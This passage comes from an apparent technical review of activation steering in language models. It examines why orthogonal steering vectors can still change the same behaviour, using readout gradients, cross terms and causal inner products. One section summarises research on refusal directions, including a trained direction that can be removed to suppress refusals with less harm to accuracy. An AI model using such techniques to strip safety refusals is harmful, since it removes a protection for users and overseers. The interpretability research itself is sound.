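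They also measured how much of the original answer's wording survived the swap and how much the set of active features changed. A perfectly isolated edit would change only the name, so most of the wording should survive and the set of active features should change little.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Wording preserved | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
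| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Each increase in the penalty reduced the overlap, but side effects didn't fall steadily. The two weaker penalties gave worse results than no penalty, and the strongest gave slightly better results.

The clearest benefit was that the intended change worked more often. The test could reveal little about harm to mathematical accuracy, because a person's name does not affect the arithmetic and accuracy held up without the penalty too. Swapping names is also much simpler than separating warmth from sycophancy. Letting the model adapt to orthogonal features is a promising alternative to altering vectors after training, but it was not tested on behavioural attributes in these experiments.

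### The evidence side by side

The table collects these results and adds one pair from Ogasawara and colleagues. "Found" means the researchers used the directions as they were, and "imposed" means they reduced the overlap on purpose. The effects are on different scales, so their sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Attributes | Overlap | Found or imposed | Observed effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
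| Openness steered, neuroticism measured, Llama 3 8B | Original vectors | Found | −3.5 out of a possible 4 | Bhandari and colleagues |
| The same pair | 0 | Imposed | −3.0 out of a possible 4 | Bhandari and colleagues |
| Myopia steered, wealth-seeking measured | 0.028 | Found | Standard deviation of 0.57, against an average of 1.51 for pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87 | Ogasawara and colleagues |
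| All pairs of seven behaviours | Varied | Found | Size of the effect unrelated to size of the overlap | Raj |
| Pairs among 67 behaviours | Varied | Found | 33% to 50% of side effects significant; cosine explains at most 19% of the variation | Ong and colleagues |
| Output language and weaker refusals | Near 0 | Found | Combination beats prompting in all four models; separate side effects not scored | Kang and colleagues |
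| Output language and conciseness | Near 0, slightly positive at late layers | Found | Combination worse than prompting on average; separate side effects not scored | Kang and colleagues |
| Reported attitude to risk and actual risk-taking | Geometrically separate | Found | 92% to 97% of the effect on risk-taking survives removal of the self-report directions | *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* |
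| Voice, tense, sentiment and subject area | Separate features whose effects add | Found | Side effects together 1.2 to 4 times the intended effect | Mueller and colleagues |
| First names and arithmetic | Reduced by a training penalty | Imposed | Accuracy unchanged with or without the penalty | Miller and colleagues |

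## Why orthogonal directions can still change the same behaviour

When Bhandari and colleagues removed all the overlap between their personality vectors, steering one trait still changed the others. Orthogonality describes only the edits made by the steering vectors, and the effects of those edits on behaviour also depend on how later layers process them.

### The condition for leaving an attribute unchanged

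Let $f_j(h)$ be the score on attribute $j$ when the model continues from activation $h$. For a small strength $\alpha$, adding the steering vector for attribute $i$ gives

$$f_j(h + \alpha v_i) \approx f_j(h) + \alpha\, \nabla f_j(h) \cdot v_i$$

The readout direction for attribute $j$ is the gradient $\nabla f_j(h)$, the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises the attribute's score fastest. Steering attribute $i$ leaves attribute $j$ unchanged only if $v_i$ is orthogonal to this readout direction. This condition doesn't involve the steering vector $v_j$, so making $v_i$ orthogonal to $v_j$ doesn't guarantee that attribute $j$ stays the same.

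Suppose $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\nabla f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. At strength 1, $v_2$ raises attribute 2 by 0.8, so it works well as a steering vector. But $v_1$ also raises attribute 2, by 0.6, although the two vectors are orthogonal. Subtracting the projection of $v_1$ on the readout direction fixes this:

$$v_1 - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

The new vector has no first-order effect on attribute 2, even though its cosine with $v_2$ is −0.6. In this case, the steering vectors must be non-orthogonal to leave attribute 2 unchanged, and making them orthogonal again would bring back the side effect.

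The reverse effect, of $v_2$ on attribute 1, depends on a separate number, $\nabla f_1 \cdot v_2$, which is zero if $\nabla f_1 = (1, 0)$. So side effects can be asymmetric, as Ong and colleagues found.

A CAA vector includes anything that accompanies the attribute in the examples, while a readout direction contains only the differences that affect the score. Steering works as long as the two have a positive dot product, so a CAA vector can be effective even at a large angle to the readout direction.

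With several attributes, each steering vector has to be orthogonal to the readout directions of all the other attributes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions this is possible unless one readout direction is a linear combination of the rest, but similar readout directions require larger edits. If two readout directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.6, the shortest edit that raises one score by 1 and leaves the other unchanged has length 1.25. At a cosine of 0.87, the shortest such edit has length 2.0.

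### Effects that grow faster than the strength

The gradient describes only small edits. For larger ones, the next terms in the approximation matter too. When a developer adds $\alpha v_i$ and $\beta v_k$ together, these are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v_i^T H v_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2\, v_k^T H v_k + \alpha\beta\, v_i^T H v_k$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f_j$, which describes how the readout direction turns as the activation moves. The last term is the cross term. It makes the effect of one edit depend on the strength of the other.

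To add a cross term to the example, let $f_2(h) = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2 + 0.5h_1h_2$ and start from $h = (0, 0)$, where the gradient is still $(0.6, 0.8)$. At strength 1, the two vectors raise attribute 2 by 0.6 and 0.8 when used separately. Together they raise it by 1.9, which is 0.5 more than the sum. Doubling both strengths quadruples this excess to 2.0.

The corrected vector $(0.64, -0.48)$ also has a large side effect at high strength. It changes attribute 2 by −0.15 at strength 1 and by −1.4 at strength 3.

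Orthogonality doesn't remove the cross term, because $v_i \cdot v_k = 0$ doesn't imply $v_i^T H v_k = 0$. A developer could choose vectors that make the cross term zero for one activation. But $H$ and the readout direction generally change from token to token, so no fixed choice of angles at one layer will remove the cross term for every prompt.

The cross term may still be small in practice, as it was in Mueller and colleagues' two small models. If it isn't small, each combination of strengths needs to be tested separately.

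### Which angles are meaningful

At a model's last layer the gradient condition is exact. Park and colleagues write the probability of the next word $y$ after a text $x$ as proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$, where $\lambda(x)$ is the final activation and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector the model stores for each word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

$$\lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

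This is linear in $\lambda$, so the readout direction is the difference between the word vectors. Park and colleagues prove that a vector that changes gender but not language must be orthogonal to the readout direction for language.

Multiplying every word vector $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-T}$, the transpose of $A$'s inverse, can change the angles between word vectors but leaves all the model's probabilities the same. The training objective therefore doesn't favour one set of angles over another.

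*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) extends this point to steering. A steering vector is a displacement and a readout is a measurement, so they transform differently when the coordinates change. Their product, which gives the first-order effect of an edit, stays the same. The cosine between two steering vectors can change, because it has meaning only relative to an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

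The freedom to change coordinates without affecting the model's output depends on where in the model one measures. Yao and colleagues show that in ordinary attention, the query and key vectors inside each head can undergo any invertible change of coordinates without affecting the output, so a cosine measured there reflects the choice of coordinates rather than the model. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so cosines may be more informative there.

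Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Gender and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian aren't, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

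To find such an inner product, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is unrelated to its value on any separable concept. This is an assumption about the word list, and the concepts may still be correlated in ordinary text. If there are also enough separable concepts to fill the space, the assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues use the simplest member, without claiming a principle for preferring it:

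$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^T\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \gamma'$$

where $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For example, if the word vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the readout directions $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.6. Their causal inner product is $4/4 - 1 = 0$, so they count as orthogonal. Multiplying $(2, 1)$ by $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives the steering vector $(0.5, 1)$. This raises the first score by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, whereas steering along $(2, 1)$ itself would raise the second score by 3.

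In Llama 2 7B, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. The ordinary inner product also worked fairly well, with exceptions such as word frequency, which overlapped with many concepts that should have been separable from it. In Gemma 2B, ordinary angles didn't reflect meaning, but the causal ones still did. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show that gradient descent in a simplified model of next-word prediction can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal, although the objective doesn't require it. This may explain why ordinary angles sometimes work.

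However, near-orthogonality under the causal inner product is weak evidence. Dividing by the covariance spreads the word vectors evenly over all directions, and in a high-dimensional space most pairs of directions are then nearly orthogonal, whatever they mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports finding this orthogonality practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't appear. Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king", which is stronger evidence because it tests the vector's effect on the model's output.

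This inner product is also hard to apply to behavioural steering. It comes from the vectors for single words at the last layer, while developers usually steer in the middle layers, and no pair of words differs only in warmth. In behavioural steering too, an ordinary right angle between two steering vectors does not guarantee that their effects are separate.

### Independence defined by intervention

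Refusal is one behaviour that several orthogonal directions can change. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found sets of several mutually orthogonal directions in which each direction, and every positive combination of them, controls whether the model refuses a request. They call these sets concept cones. The gradient condition allows such sets because many orthogonal directions can have a positive dot product with a single readout direction.

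"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" concludes that orthogonal directions aren't necessarily independent under intervention. It defines a stricter property, representational independence, which two directions have if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected, counting both linear and non-linear effects across the layers. Testing for it requires an experiment on the model, because measuring the angle between the directions isn't enough.

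Even when two directions are representationally independent, meaning that edits along them don't disturb each other inside the model, both edits can still change the same output. Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions that all control refusal.

They also reduced side effects without setting any angle between attributes. They trained a refusal direction with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests when the direction is removed from the activations. Removing an ordinary difference-of-averages direction lowered TruthfulQA scores in all seven models tested. Removing the trained direction lowered them by 40% less on average, which suggests that penalising a measured effect is a workable alternative to penalising overlap.

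### Different vectors with the same effect

We also learn little about behaviour from the angle between two vectors, because many vectors can steer an attribute equally well. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) write the first-order change in all the logits as $\alpha J v$, where the rows of $J$ are the gradients of the individual logits. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect to first order. We could not then identify $v$ as the true direction for the attribute by any test of the output.

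The angle between two vectors can change without changing the effect of either one. Suppose an activation has three components and the third has no effect on later layers. The vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ are orthogonal. Changing them to $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 2)$ leaves the effect of each the same but gives them a cosine of 0.8. Replacing the second with $(0, 1, -2)$ makes the cosine −0.8.

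The argument holds even if every direction affects the model's output in some way. A vector in 4,096 dimensions has to meet only five conditions to have specified first-order effects on five attribute scores. It can change freely in the other 4,091 dimensions, though this may alter things the five scores don't measure. Choosing the shortest vector with the desired effects removes this freedom, and the angles between such vectors then depend on the readout directions.

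Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They added random orthogonal vectors of length 1 to the steering vector and compared the trait scores with those from the original vector. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they treat as negligible.

This result is not very striking, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any given readout direction and so should hardly change one trait. The perturbation may also have been small, because the method does not scale the steering vector itself to length 1.

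Venkatesh and Kurapath's logit measurements show that the outputs differed. Perturbations as long as the steering vector moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as much as steering did. They stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the logits even more, but that replacement both removes the effect of steering and adds a random effect. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the total change is about 1.4 times either one, close to what they found in Qwen.

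Two methods of making each vector, one using average differences and the other using the main axis of variation, gave vectors whose cosines with each other ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. Both vectors may work equally well, or neither may have much effect.

There is also no good evidence that most directions have no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from the variation in activations over 200 prompts, which can span at most 199 directions after subtracting the average. This method would make nearly the whole space look unused, regardless of its effect on later layers. They acknowledge that they didn't verify the link with $J$. The experiments therefore support the modest claim that a steering vector can change a good deal with little effect on its trait, so the angle between two such vectors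 is unreliable evidence of independence.

### More features than dimensions

Crowding forces some of a model's concept directions to overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three concepts that can vary independently but have to share a plane. At most two of their directions can be orthogonal to each other, whichever inner product is used.

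Crowding more concept directions into a space than it has dimensions also makes it impossible to recover the mix of concepts from an activation difference. For example, three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so raising all three concepts equally gives the same difference as raising none. Gao and colleagues prove the general case.

They use this to explain why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They compared each prompt's activation with that of the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept. They hypothesise that the part of a steering vector along this difference drives the change, while the part at right angles to it can help or hinder, depending on an unobservable mix of concepts. In a test on 100 concepts, prompts with similar activation differences didn't start to show the concept at similar steering strengths (correlation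 −0.034).

That result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that crowding is the cause, since readout directions that change from prompt to prompt would have the same effect. In another test, shrinking the orthogonal part raised both the strength at which the concept appeared and the strength at which the text broke down. Shrinking that part makes the whole edit smaller, which could explain both changes.

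Small overlaps may add up when a developer combines many features. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, studies edits that leak onto features that should stay off. In a linear system, positive and negative leaks tend to cancel. If each feature passes through a ReLU, the negative leaks become zero and the positive ones remain, so the average leak rises from zero to 0.4 standard deviations. Zhou derives a limit on how many features a developer can combine before unwanted ones switch on, and argues that this limit is lower for correlated features.

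The predicted trends held for features from CLEVR, a dataset of scenes with simple coloured shapes, but Zhou didn't test behavioural attributes in a language model. The figure of 0.4 standard deviations for the leak is also based on the assumption that features respond to any positive input. If a feature needs a higher input to switch on, small leaks don't affect it. Zhou notes that ReLU doesn't make crossing such a threshold more likely.

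Crowding is a poor explanation for the large side effects between personality traits. It forces some overlap among thousands of features, but it doesn't force the five readout directions to be close together, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has ample room for five orthogonal directions. Ong and colleagues' random vectors are further evidence against this explanation, since they overlap with every feature at chance level but had far smaller side effects than real steering vectors.

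### Attributes linked in meaning

Complete independence isn't a coherent goal for some pairs of attributes. A two-line answer can't explain every step, so steering towards conciseness has to reduce explanation depth at some point.

Independent control of two attributes makes sense as a goal if they are causally separable, meaning that someone can write replies with every combination of them. Warmth and sycophancy pass this test, because a reply can be warm and sycophantic, warm and frank, cold and sycophantic, or cold and frank. Their correlation in human writing may make independent control harder to achieve, but it is still a sensible goal. Concision and detail fail the test, because nobody can write a reply that is both very concise and very detailed.

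Many pairs lie in between. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured causal inner products between 28 language contrasts, such as English–French, in three models. Contrasts with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal. The researchers accept that rescaling by the covariance can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they rely on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between languages. Removing such overlap could remove part of the concept.

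Nested categories are a clearer case, since a text can't become more about dogs without becoming more about animals. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* proves a relationship between such hierarchies and the geometry of their representations. A constraint that makes every pair of attributes orthogonal ignores differences in how the attributes are linked. A better target for linked attributes would be the smallest side effect people can achieve when they rewrite a text to raise one attribute and try to hold the other steady.

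### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations predict different patterns, so experiments can distinguish them. The first step is to estimate the first-order effect by steering slightly in both directions:

$$\nabla f_j \cdot v_i \approx \frac{f_j(h + \epsilon v_i) - f_j(h - \epsilon v_i)}{2\epsilon}$$

Subtracting the behaviour score at a small negative steering strength from the score at the equal positive strength cancels the second-order effects, so the difference estimates the direction's first-order effect. For multiple-choice scores, a developer can instead compute the whole gradient. For judged text, small steering strengths produce small changes, so the estimate needs many prompts.

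The second step is to score attribute $j$ with neither vector, with each vector alone and with both. Leaving out terms beyond the second order,

$$B_{\text{both}} - B_i - B_k + B_{\text{neither}} = \alpha\beta\, v_i^T H v_k$$

where each $B$ is the score under that condition. If the right-hand side is the main reason the effects don't add, doubling both strengths should roughly quadruple the difference. The scores also have to stay clear of the ends of their scale, where any two effects would stop adding.

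| Explanation | Expected pattern | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit lies partly along another attribute's readout direction | A side effect proportional to strength, even for small edits | Remove that part of the edit and see whether the side effect disappears |
| Second-order effects | A side effect that grows faster than the strength, or depends on another edit | Double the strengths and compare the edits separately and together |
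| Crowding | Small effects on many unrelated attributes, increasing as more vectors are added | Compare with random vectors of the same length |
| Linked meaning | A side effect that also appears when people rewrite the text | Ask people to write all four combinations |

The table has no row for the choice of inner product because that choice changes which vectors count as orthogonal, not how they affect the model. More than one explanation can apply to the same pair, so the checks should estimate how much each contributes. An effect that remains after all the checks may come from the scoring, for example if one judge infers several traits from the same answer.

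Linear probes can find directions that the model doesn't use, so they can't always substitute for the gradient. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. A probe could identify gender perfectly from this neuron, but changing it wouldn't affect the output, so the gradient along it would be zero. Ong and colleagues' best predictor of side effects relies on probes, so it shares this weakness.

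Interventions can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues show that a learned edit can link the gender neuron to a separate direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Gender then appears to determine the verb's form, although the model never uses it that way. They found similar false links in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. An edit that raises warmth without changing sycophancy therefore shows control over the two behaviours, but doesn't prove that the model represents them separately.
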